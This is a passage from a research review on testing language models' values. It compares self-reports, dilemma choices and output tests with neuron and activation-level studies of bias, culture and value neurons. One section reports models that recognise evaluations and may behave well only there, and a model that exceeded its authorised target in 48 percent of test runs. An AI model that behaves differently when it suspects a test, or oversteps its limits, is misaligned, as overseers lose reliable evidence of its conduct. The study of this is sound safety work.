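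Even that success may not carry over to other behaviour. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had models carry out 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 working habits, such as whether a model searches the web or points out that the user's requirements conflict. They then asked 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which behaviour was typical of them. The answers matched the model's most common behaviour for 51 percent of the habits, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra got 70 percent right, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 35 percent. These results concern working habits rather than values, but they show that even recent models describe their own behaviour rather unreliably.

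Asking models to reason about their values before acting doesn't eliminate the gap between their stated values and their behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios and found that the two still diverged when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it closer to the stated values than intervening in the reasoning did.

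### What this means for dilemmas

Forced-choice dilemmas avoid some weaknesses of questionnaires because their options describe acts and needn't name a value. But the options can still show which answer looks better. In C-Voice, for example, the option that gives up the value is meant to be short-sighted or selfish.

A model's choice in a dilemma is also only a stated choice, and how much that matters depends on what people use the model for. When a user asks whether to report her friend, the model's recommendation is its behaviour, so a dilemma written as a request for advice is a small sample of that behaviour. However, Chetvergov and colleagues found that a model can rank values differently when it writes freely.

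An employer might instead give the model access to the company's expense records and let it approve claims. Using its choice of "report him" in a story to predict how it would handle this different kind of task requires separate evidence. Chiu and colleagues found a link between rating privacy highly and refusing dangerous requests, which is some evidence that choices in dilemmas can predict other behaviour, but refusing a request differs a lot from processing claims. A more direct test would give the model a month of claims that includes the invented dinners, without mentioning honesty or fraud, and check whether it flags them.

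## What tests of outputs can miss

Suppose a model given that test flags every invented dinner in a month of claims. It may have checked the receipts against the staff calendar and found that the guests were elsewhere. Or it may flag any dinner for more than six people, and the invented ones all happened to be large. The two procedures give identical results for that month, but the second will later miss a fake lunch for two and wrongly flag a real office party.

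The same problem can affect any test of outputs. Call the two mechanisms $M_1$ and $M_2$, and let $T$ be the set of inputs in the test. It is possible that

$$M_1(x)=M_2(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in T, \qquad M_1(x')\neq M_2(x')\ \text{ for some } x'\notin T$$

Any score calculated from the answers to $T$ is then the same for both mechanisms, so the score alone can't show which one the model has. Bayes' rule expresses this as odds:

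$$\frac{P(M_1\mid\text{answers})}{P(M_2\mid\text{answers})}=\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid M_1)}{P(\text{answers}\mid M_2)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is 1, because both mechanisms predict the same answers. If the calendar check seemed three times as likely as the head count before the test, it is still three times as likely afterwards. Testing another thousand claims won't change this ratio if the invented dinners among them are all large too.

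A test does rule out every mechanism that would have given different answers. This argument is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which holds even for someone who knows everything an agent would do. Here the mechanisms respond differently to some inputs, so adding the right input to the test would distinguish them. A test case describing one small invented dinner would be enough, but someone has to think of including it.

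Failures that look alike can have different mechanisms in real models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a user's remark that he thought the answer was C. Another was a fake earlier turn in which the model seemed to have chosen C. For each cue, the researchers found a direction that separates questions where the model followed the cue from questions where it kept the right answer.

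The two cues produced different directions, which in Llama 3.1 8B were partly opposite. Subtracting a cue's direction corrected between 7 and 20 percent of the errors, depending on the model, while subtracting a random direction corrected under 5 percent. The directions therefore affect the answers but do not explain most of the errors. Someone who only counted wrong answers could easily call both failures sycophancy and look for a single fix.

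### A word read as a colour

Jung and colleagues suspected that safety training teaches models to answer direct questions about prejudice well without making them fairer in other tasks. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar gap by comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The paper distinguishes explicit bias, which a model shows when someone asks it directly about a group, from implicit bias, which it shows only in indirect tasks.

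The 9,232 prompts covered stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed. Explicit prompts asked, for example, how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. The two kinds matched in length, word order and phrasing.

| Stereotyped answers (percent) | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
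| Explicit prompts | 49.6 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1 | 91.4 | 50 |

After post-training, the model scored far better on direct questions but worse on the pairing task, where its bias beyond chance grew from 14 points to 41. The improvement on direct questions may be smaller than it looks, because a base model that answered them roughly at random could also score near 50 percent. Still, a developer who asked only direct questions would have reported that post-training succeeded.

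Two variations of the pairing task suggested that this happened because the aligned model was reading "black" as a colour. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model made the stereotyped pairing 38.5 percent of the time. When they added a prefix to show that the words meant colours, it did so 93.6 percent of the time, nearly the same as with no prefix.

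Sun and colleagues checked this in a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, using activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one text and saves its activations at a chosen word. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, replacing the activations at one position with the saved ones. Nothing else about the second run changes, so any difference in the output comes from the saved activations.

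Here the first text was a pairing prompt, and the saved activations were those for "black" and "white". The second text asked what a placeholder word referred to, race or colour, and the researchers put the saved activations in the placeholder's position. They did this separately with activations from every layer and averaged the results into a score:

$$r=\Delta P_{\text{colour}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

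Each $\Delta P$ is how much the patch raised the probability of that answer. A positive score means the activations favoured "colour". The aligned model scored 0.188 with words from the ordinary pairing prompts, 0.189 with words labelled as colours, and −0.345 with names. The base model's score on the ordinary prompts was close to neutral, at −0.022, so post-training seems to have shifted the interpretation towards colour.

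This result shows how the model reads the word, but not whether that reading affects the pairing. To test this, the researchers saved the activations for the two words from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, a little over half of the way to 50 percent. Pairings of "black" with weapons fell the most, from 90 to 57.5 percent. The insertions worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. If they worked only by disrupting the model's usual processing, late insertions might be expected to have a larger effect, although the pairing may already be determined by then.

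Sun and colleagues propose that post-training gave the model safeguards against racial stereotypes, and that these stay inactive when the model reads "black" as a colour. The results with names in the 70B model fit this well. The 8B model is a less convincing example. Its aligned version gave stereotyped answers to 61.1 percent of the explicit prompts, so any safeguards it has are weak even when the question is plainly about the association. The researchers found the contrast between explicit and implicit bias in the 70B model but did the patching in the 8B model, which doesn't clearly show that contrast.

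### Whether this is racial bias

Sun and colleagues count the model's answers as racially biased even if it is pairing words with colours rather than races, because they judge bias from the perceiver's side. They consider a pairing biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the model was representing people or colours, since a Black pupil who asks a chatbot for help with a word exercise and gets "black – guilty" reads the same answer either way.

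The definition is reasonable for deciding whether an output is offensive, but it measures the model's values poorly. The target of 50 percent assumes that an unbiased model would pair the words at random. English speakers use "black mark" for a fault and "white lie" for a harmless lie, and many revolvers are black. A model that had learned only these facts could score close to 100 percent. Names are a better test of how the model treats people because they clearly refer to people, and with names the 70B model leaned slightly the other way. Its score of 91.4 percent is therefore weak evidence of a priority that ranks White people above Black people, even in the behavioural sense.

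The mechanism behind a harmful answer affects who is likely to be harmed, though it doesn't make the harm to them any smaller. A habit that appears only when "black" could mean a colour is unlikely to affect a job applicant named DeShawn, so if a model rejects him unfairly, the cause is probably something else. The risk is greater for a person whom a form or witness statement describes only as "black", in wording that a model could misread.

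The right fix also depends on the mechanism behind the bias. Karvonen and Marks made hiring decisions fairer by removing race from the model's activations, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced bias by adding race to them. Using the hiring method on the pairing task might do nothing, or it might make the model more likely to read "black" and "white" as colours rather than races.

Sun and colleagues also retrained the 8B model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. Stereotyped pairings fell to 42.4 percent, and explicit bias fell from 61.1 to 0.5 percent when they retrained all the layers, but the model then failed to give a clear answer to 16.8 percent of questions, up from 0.7 percent. One training answer said that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination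 as well as to recognise race. Inserting activations is therefore a better test of the colour explanation, although its effect was smaller.

### Knowledge that a false sentence overrides

A model that tells an Indonesian host to unwrap a present in front of the guest may not know the local custom, or may know it and fail to use it. The advice is the same in both cases. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes with CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. A language model wrote the scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes countries' customs. Most of these customs are norms, not values, but the same uncertainty arises when a model's advice conflicts with a country's values.

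In a scenario set in Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the custom is to open it later. Three open models gave advice in response to prompts that included different information, such as the country's name, the true custom, or a false statement that people open gifts immediately. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. The judges were not given the false statement, and their verdicts matched human labels about 86 percent of the time.

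| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The figures are the percentage of advice that matched the custom. Every model did worse after reading one false sentence than with no information at all. The second row shows that the models often gave the right advice when given only the country's name, so the low scores in the bottom row don't mean they knew little about other countries. The second row doesn't show whether a model could still use that knowledge after reading the false sentence.

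Arif and colleagues therefore blocked attention to the false sentence in two of the models. Attention is the step in which a language model's calculation at one token draws on activations at earlier tokens. The researchers stopped every token after the user's message from drawing on the false sentence. In a sample of 400 scenarios, the share of advice that matched the custom rose from 18.0 to 58.0 percent in Llama and from 14.2 to 66.5 percent in Gemma. Without the sentence in the prompt, the shares were 58.8 and 68.0 percent, so blocking it undid nearly all of its effect.

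The researchers then divided the scenarios by whether the model gave the right advice when the prompt contained only the country.

| Matching advice despite a false custom (percent) | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model right from the country alone, nothing blocked | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Same scenarios, sentence blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Model wrong from the country alone, nothing blocked | 7.3 | 7.0 |
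| Same scenarios, sentence blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Blocking helped mainly where the model already had the knowledge. In those scenarios, the false sentence overrode the knowledge without erasing it. Qwen's design mostly rules out this kind of blocking, so the researchers overwrote the activations at the false sentence instead and found the same pattern.

Blocking a sentence in every layer is close to deleting it from the prompt, so it adds little to a comparison of advice with and without the sentence. Blocking it in only a few layers is more informative because it can show where a model incorporates the sentence, which outputs alone cannot. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 had 73 percent of the effect of blocking it in every layer. For layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48, the figure was 86 percent. The models also incorporated true sentences at the same depth as false ones, apparently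 with little comparison to their other information about the country.

The diagnosis matters because training meant to fix ignorance made the problem worse. When Arif and colleagues trained Llama to give the right advice from a country's name, its score rose by 11.8 points on prompts that named only the country, but fell from 17.3 to 5.7 percent on prompts that included a false statement. Adding training examples that corrected false statements raised the latter score to 85.4 percent, and to 85.9 percent for countries that were not in the training data. But when the stated custom was true, all three models then did 5 to 7 points worse than before training. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

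It's unclear whether a model should resist the sentence, since a host who says that people open gifts at once may know her own guests better than the Cultural Atlas does. Following her account could reflect a priority for what users say over general knowledge, rather than a preference for American customs. The models do have a separate tendency of the second kind. When the prompt named no country, their advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. A count of bad advice to Indonesians would combine trust in what the user says with the assumptions a model makes when the user leaves something out.

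### Models that recognise a test

The large dinners misled the tester by accident, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only there, so even a long list of good results would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card for OpenAI's latest models, a report on their abilities and risks. One of the card's main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz comments that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it.

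This awareness makes even a perfect score hard to interpret. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have learned to recognise this sort of scenario. Transformer, an AI news site, pointed out that Astra voiced much more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

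A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model never oversteps when it recognises a test, and oversteps with probability $p$ otherwise. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test scenarios, the failure rate in the test will be about

$$(1-r)\,p$$

Suppose a model passes all 100 independent scenarios in a test. We can then say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate in the test is at most about 3 percent. If the model recognises none of the scenarios as tests, the same limit applies to ordinary use. But if it recognises 90 percent of them and always behaves well when it does, its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 30 percent.

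A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Researchers can check by comparing its behaviour in runs where it mentions a test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. But the second group may include runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most extreme, which could itself change the model's behaviour. Building the test from real records, such as old expense claims, would make it harder to recognise. Researchers with access to the model's activations could also look for a pattern that tracks recognition, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

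Value benchmarks are probably easy for a model to recognise, because few users ask an assistant to rate its agreement with 40 statements or to pick between two opposed options. Song and colleagues found that models can often identify which value a questionnaire item measures, so a model may be able to both detect the test and infer the approved answer.

### When outputs are enough

Defenders of output tests can reply that outputs revealed most of these problems before anyone looked inside the models. The pairing task exposed the bias that direct questions missed, and the versions with names and colour labels pointed to the colour reading before Sun and colleagues patched anything. In CultureLens, the advice showed the damage done by a false sentence. The hiring study found its racial gaps by making the prompts more realistic.

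Some of the most useful findings in CultureLens came from outputs alone. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, the share of advice that matched the true custom fell to between 5.0 and 7.5 percent in all three models. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, the share rose to 43.2 percent in Llama, 59.5 percent in Gemma and 91.0 percent in Qwen. Anyone can run the same comparison on a model whose internals are secret. The result gives users a reason to state their doubts and developers a reason to worry about models that look up information in documents containing errors.

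A model's outputs are also what affect people. If a model rejects an applicant because of her name, she has grounds for complaint whatever the internal cause, and she doesn't need to identify it.

Evidence from inside a model is also limited to the inputs tested. Sun and colleagues averaged their results over 40 prompts for each stereotype, and Arif and colleagues blocked the false sentence in 400 scenarios. A mechanism that operates on those inputs might not operate on others. But internal evidence can suggest where to test next. For example, if a model takes in a stated custom without checking it, a tester should try false customs from sources that look authoritative. Much of the value of the internal access that auditors want may come from finding such inputs.

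One harmful output is enough to disprove the claim that a model never produces any. Outputs can also be used to estimate how often a model fails, if the test is a random sample of its real work. Suppose an employer replays 1,000 randomly chosen expense claims and finds that the model handles 20 of them wrongly. The estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. This estimate holds however the model judges the claims, whether by checking calendars or counting guests, but it assumes that future claims will resemble past ones and that the model treats replayed claims the same way as live ones.

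The mechanism matters once those assumptions fail. If the company bans large dinners, staff who invent claims will invent small ones, and an error rate from last year's records will be a poor estimate of the model's future errors. The mechanism also matters to a developer choosing between repairs, as the training experiment with CultureLens shows. A researcher who says that the model flags invented dinners because it values honesty is making a claim about the mechanism, and needs evidence that would have been different if the model had only been counting guests.

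## Neurons that respond to particular values

One place to look for such evidence is the model's neurons. If some of them respond to honesty more than to other values, a researcher can switch them off and ask again whether the user should report her friend. If support for honesty drops and little else changes, the model probably encodes honesty in the causal sense. Hu and colleagues tried this with twelve Chinese values. (Some papers use "value neuron" for something else. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), it means a neuron that tracks how much reward the model can expect, which has nothing to do with honesty or loyalty.)

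### Counting how often a neuron fires

Hu and colleagues used four aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and InternLM3. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Feed the model the 6,000 C-Voice stories for one value, each with its two choices and a rationale for upholding the value.
2. For every neuron, record the share of tokens on which it fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. Doing this for all the values gives each neuron twelve firing rates.
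3. Divide each rate by the sum of the twelve, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few values account for most of the firing.
5. Keep the 1.5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy for English texts, or 2 percent for Chinese texts, and assign each to the values for which it fires often enough.
6. Set one value's neurons to zero and ask the model about new dilemmas.

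If $p_v$ is a neuron's firing rate for value $v$, its share and its entropy are

$$\hat p_v=\frac{p_v}{\sum_{k=1}^{12}p_k},\qquad H=-\sum_{v=1}^{12}\hat p_v\ln \hat p_v$$

For example, a neuron might fire on 40 percent of the tokens for patriotism and 2 percent of the tokens for each of the other eleven values. These rates add up to 0.62, so patriotism's share is 0.645 and each other value's share is 0.032. Patriotism contributes 0.28 to the entropy and the other eleven values together contribute 1.22, giving an entropy of 1.50.

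| Firing rates | Entropy |
|---|---|
| The same for all twelve values | 2.48 (ln 12) |
| 40% for one value, 2% for eleven | 1.50 |
| 4% for one value, 0.2% for eleven | 1.50 |
| 40% for two values, 2% for ten | 1.52 |

The third row shows why step 5 needs a minimum firing rate, since entropy does not reflect how often a neuron fires overall. In the last row, a neuron that responds equally to two values scores almost the same as one that responds to a single value. A low score therefore means that a neuron is selective, but not that it responds to only one value.

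The selected set is also large. Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 neurons of this kind, so 1.5 percent is nearly 6,900, or several hundred per value.

A bigger difficulty is that the texts for each value describe both the choice that upholds it and the choice that gives it up. A neuron that fires throughout a story about dedication may be responding to bosses, overtime and missed family dinners. The entropy score finds neurons that respond to the stories about a value, regardless of which choice those neurons favour.

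### What happened when the neurons went silent

For the test, Hu and colleagues used the 200 separate stories for each value. They told the model not to refuse and asked it to state its percentage of support for each option, with brief reasoning. They compared the model's support for the value-upholding option before and after switching off each set of neurons.

The researchers switched off the neurons for one value at a time and counted a success if that value was among the four that lost the most support. All four models met this criterion for most of the values. Chance alone would produce about four successes across the twelve values, so a model needs well over four before the result means much. Switching off the neurons affected Mistral more than Llama 3, and Qwen2.5 more than InternLM3.

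Hu and colleagues suggest that Mistral reacted strongly because it supported the values most to begin with. Another possible explanation is that the damage simply pushed models towards a support rate of 50 percent, in which case a model starting at 90 percent would lose 40 points and one starting at 60 percent only 10. Neither explanation fits Qwen2.5, which started with the lowest support and still fell further than InternLM3.

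Switching off neurons found with Chinese texts had a larger effect than switching off those found with English texts. Hu and colleagues think Chinese texts give a stronger signal, perhaps because the values are Chinese. But they kept 2 percent of neurons for Chinese and 1.5 percent for English, so they switched off about a third more neurons in the Chinese runs. Until someone repeats the comparison with equal numbers, this difference is at least as good an explanation.

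In Mistral, the neurons for justice and for the rule of law overlapped heavily in both languages, and switching off either set strongly affected support for the other value. Both results fit the definitions, since justice in C-Voice includes legal fairness. They would also fit if the neurons respond to courts, judges and laws, which probably appear in both sets of stories.

Hu and colleagues also tried to find better neurons using other datasets. They replaced the equality stories with 6,000 items from BBQ, the test of stereotyping, and the rule-of-law stories with 4,000 items from two safety tests. The neurons they then found in Mistral had less effect on support for these two values, and they conclude that C-Voice is the better dataset. The comparison favours C-Voice, though, because its test stories come from the same generator as the stories used to find the neurons. The swap also gave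 equality a different format from the other values. A neuron that responds to short quiz questions would now look like an equality neuron, and switching it off would have little effect on the model's response to a story about a dilemma.

Another comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons drive the model's choices. The researchers also looked for neurons that fired while Llama 3 wrote its own answers to the Chinese dilemmas. These had less effect than the neurons that fired while the model read ready-made rationales. Neurons that drive choices should be easier to find while the model is choosing. The rationales, however, argue explicitly for the value, so they contain many of the words people use to praise it.

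### Neurons for opposite sides of a value

A better way to find value neurons would be to keep the topic the same and change only the value. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does roughly this with a method called ValueLocate, which covers the four groups of values in Schwartz's circle, such as openness to change.

Their dataset contains 640 descriptions of people, half of whom hold one of these values and half its opposite, and 15,000 open questions about everyday situations. GPT-4o wrote most of it. A prompt tells the model to forget who it is, adopt the described person's outlook and answer a question. For each neuron, the researchers calculate

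$$\delta = p^{+}-p^{-}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the share of prompts on which the neuron is active when the person holds the value, and $p^{-}$ is the share when the person holds its opposite. A neuron with $\delta$ of at least 0.03 counts as supporting the value, and one with −0.03 or less as opposing it. Fewer than 0.4 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons qualified, most of them in the middle layers.

Su and colleagues regard switching these neurons off as meaningless. They don't explain this at length, but switching off can only take something away, while a value has two sides and a researcher may want to push the model towards either. To strengthen a value, they therefore change each activation $m$ to

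$$m'=\begin{cases} m\,(1+\gamma\delta) & \text{if } \delta\ge 0.03\\ \min(0,m) & \text{if } \delta\le -0.03\\ m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A neuron that is active on 60 percent of the prompts for openness and 50 percent of those for its opposite has a $\delta$ of 0.10. With $\gamma$ set to 2, as in the main tests, the edit multiplies its activation by 1.2. The edit also removes any positive activation from opposing neurons, which are the only ones it switches off. Reversing the rule weakens the value.

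A language model then scored the edited models' answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. Llama 3.1 8B's average scores on the four values ranged from 4.08 to 4.68, compared with 3.65 to 4.42 when the researchers edited neurons chosen by three earlier methods. Increasing $\gamma$ raised the scores further, and the reversed edits lowered them.

The neurons were found using prompts that ask the model to play a character, so some may be involved in role-play rather than in any value the model holds. However, the edits still worked on test prompts without a character description, so the neurons do more than respond to the description. The scoring is a weaker point because an answer about whether to quit a job and travel could dwell on adventure and score high for openness, yet still advise against quitting.

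*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model must pick between an action that fits a value and one that doesn't. Llama 3 8B picked the action that fits achievement 6 percent of the time before editing and 52 percent after the researchers edited 3 percent of the neurons. This is good evidence that neurons can change which option a model favours, but weaker evidence that they normally determine its choice, since an edit can push a model far outside its usual range.

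### Whether any neurons would do

Editing several hundred neurons may change a model's answers regardless of what those neurons do. The obvious control is to edit an equal number of neurons chosen at random. Hu and colleagues report no such control, but the neurons for the other eleven values partly serve as a substitute, because general damage should lower support for all values, not mainly the target. Su and colleagues edited 10 to 50 value neurons at a time and found that scores rose with the number edited, while editing random neurons made no substantial difference. Yang and colleagues also found that random edits changed the model little.

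*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows why this control matters, since two of its results would both have looked like successes without the random edits. The study looked for neurons that make a model repeat itself endlessly. In one small model with reasoning mode on, the chosen edit left 1 of 48 answers looping, but four out of five random edits did at least as well. With reasoning mode off, the chosen edit left no loops, while random edits left 8 percent of answers looping.

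The edited model also has to remain competent, because a model that can no longer follow a story will give different answers to dilemmas. Hu and colleagues report no test of general ability. Su and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the quality of the text. They chose the cut-off of 0.03 because the quality levelled off there, which means that editing more neurons made the writing worse. Yang and colleagues used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 65.7 to 64.1 percent, and the scores of two other models changed by 0.2 points or less.

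The most thorough checks come from research on culture. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object to counting how often neurons fire. The count ignores negative activations, which also carry information, and not every word in a text about a culture necessarily expresses something about that culture. They instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer to a question about everyday customs:

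$$s=n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n}\approx P(\text{answer})-P(\text{answer}\mid n=0)$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. The derivative measures how sensitive $P$ is to a small change in $n$, so multiplying it by $n$ approximates the effect of switching the neuron off. This avoids switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time.

They subtracted each neuron's score on a version that showed only the answer options, which removed neurons that help with multiple-choice tests in general. They also removed neurons that matter for simple reading questions whose answer is a country's name. They used questions about food, work and sport to find the neurons, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of their six models, with averages over ten random sets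 of neurons.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, customs | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, customs | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

In Gemma, switching off the culture neurons mainly lowered scores on questions about customs. In Llama, it also lowered common-sense scores by nearly 25 points, so the name "culture neurons" overstates how specific they are to culture. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some of the common-sense questions involve culture, but that can hardly explain why the drop was so large in Llama and less than 5 points in another model. Hu and colleagues used an earlier version of that Llama model but did not run a general test, so it is unclear whether their value neurons also affect abilities unrelated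 to values.

Yamamoto and colleagues also had the models predict how people in a given country answer the World Values Survey, a task that measures knowledge of other people's values rather than the models' own priorities. Switching off the culture neurons lowered scores significantly more than switching off random ones in three of the six models. In two others, scores rose slightly.

### A value or its vocabulary

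Even with good controls, a value neuron might respond only to the words that usually accompany a value. Researchers had the same argument over "knowledge neurons". In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported that a handful of neurons could hold a fact, such as the capital of Canada. Their evidence was that suppressing those neurons made the right answer less probable. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In BERT, an early language model, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those".

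Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less probable. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word (one can write "scattered rioting") but is mostly used with plural nouns. The neuron's effect seemed to depend on which words occur together, not on the grammatical rule. The edits overturned at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. Hu and colleagues, however, cite this paper as showing that neurons can encode factual knowledge.

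The second of these findings doesn't apply well to values, because Niu and colleagues edited a few neurons, while the value studies mostly edit hundreds or thousands, and Yang and colleagues changed far more than 5 percent of choices. The problem of word patterns is still relevant. Suppose that Hu and colleagues' patriotism neurons respond to soldiers, flags and the word "motherland". Without those neurons, the model may understand stories about patriotism less well and give vaguer answers, which would lower its support for patriotism in particular. Removing neurons that encode patriotism as a priority would produce the same result. Neither the comparison with other values' neurons nor a random control can distinguish between the two explanations, and a general knowledge test might miss such a narrow loss of understanding.

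The test stories are new, but they don't help much either, because they cover the same two conflicts per value as the stories used to find the neurons. A researcher could ask the edited model simple questions about each story, such as who offered the narrator a job, to check that it still understands the text. Another check is to rewrite the stories without the usual vocabulary.

Niu and colleagues offer a further test that would suit values, which is to check whether an edit that changes one statement also changes its reverse. After they used a different editing method to make a model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". If a set of neurons encodes honesty as a priority, switching them off should make a model less willing to recommend reporting the friend and more willing to agree that the user can keep quiet.

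Some evidence suggests that neurons can respond to values rather than just vocabulary. Su and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the names of values and related key words out of its character descriptions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found neurons that make a model express a value more strongly when researchers amplify them, and automatic descriptions suggest that many of these neurons represent abstract ideas, not particular words. But such descriptions are unreliable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 described the neurons of the older GPT-2. The descriptions predicted the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority.

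Culture has also been hard to separate from language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the entropy score to texts from six cultures, each in its own language, and then excluded every neuron that was also specific to the language. This left an average of 57 percent of the culture neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the remaining neurons for a culture made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts, with about three-quarters of the effect of switching off all the neurons for that culture. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

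Yamamoto and colleagues tried to repeat this in Gemma 3 12B and could not. Only 60 neurons remained for Danish culture and 80 for German, and switching them off hardly affected how well the model predicted the texts and didn't noticeably change its answers to questions about customs. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. Their failure isn't conclusive, because they used the aligned version of the model, whereas Namazifard and Galke used the base version, and they asked the questions about customs in English. Hu and colleagues avoid this particular confusion because all twelve values share a language within each run. But the failed replication shows how easily the entropy score can pick up some other difference between sets of texts.

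*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral judgements with judgements about other norms in 14 models. The models responded more strongly to the moral examples, which made any neuron involved in judging seem specific to morality on a simple comparison. After correcting for this, the study found mostly neurons shared by moral and other judgements. Only one family of models had neurons with a small effect specific to morality. There were a few hundred of these, and they responded more to the subject matter of the examples than to the moral standard.

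### Values that share neurons

Editing the neurons for one value also tends to strengthen others, so a developer cannot use them to adjust each value independently. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by editing the neurons for one of Schwartz's values and checking the other nine. They divided each unintended rise by the rise they got when they targeted that other value directly. The ratio averaged 0.40, compared with 0.67 for an earlier method that shifts all of a layer's activations at once.

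Most of the spillover from the neuron edits stayed within the same part of Schwartz's circle, for example between achievement and power. Yang and colleagues reasonably regard some of it as unavoidable, since people who care about one of these values tend to care about the other. So if editing "rule of law" neurons also lowers support for justice, the experiment isn't necessarily flawed, because the model may have no separate justice neurons.

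Individual neurons are not very general either. The neuron that contributed most to Gemma's answers about customs helped with only 29 percent of the questions that Yamamoto and colleagues examined, and the questions it helped with were scattered across topics and countries. It seems to store assorted facts more than it controls cultural awareness in general.

There is also no clear point at which a set of value neurons is complete. When Yang and colleagues edited 1 percent of Llama 3 8B's neurons, the model chose the action that fits achievement 33 percent of the time. This rose to 52 percent when they edited 3 percent of the neurons and 64 percent when they edited 5 percent, though by then the quality of the model's writing had begun to decline. To find these neurons, they trained a probe to find a direction for achievement across a whole layer, then picked the neurons whose outputs pointed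 most nearly along that direction or against it, rather than studying neurons one at a time.

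## Directions that represent values, and what changing them shows

Many researchers skip the neurons and work with directions, which can capture a value that is spread over thousands of activations.

### Building a direction and adding it

The usual method is called difference in means. A researcher collects a model's answers, sorts them into those that express a value and those that don't, and records the activations at one layer for each answer. The direction is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

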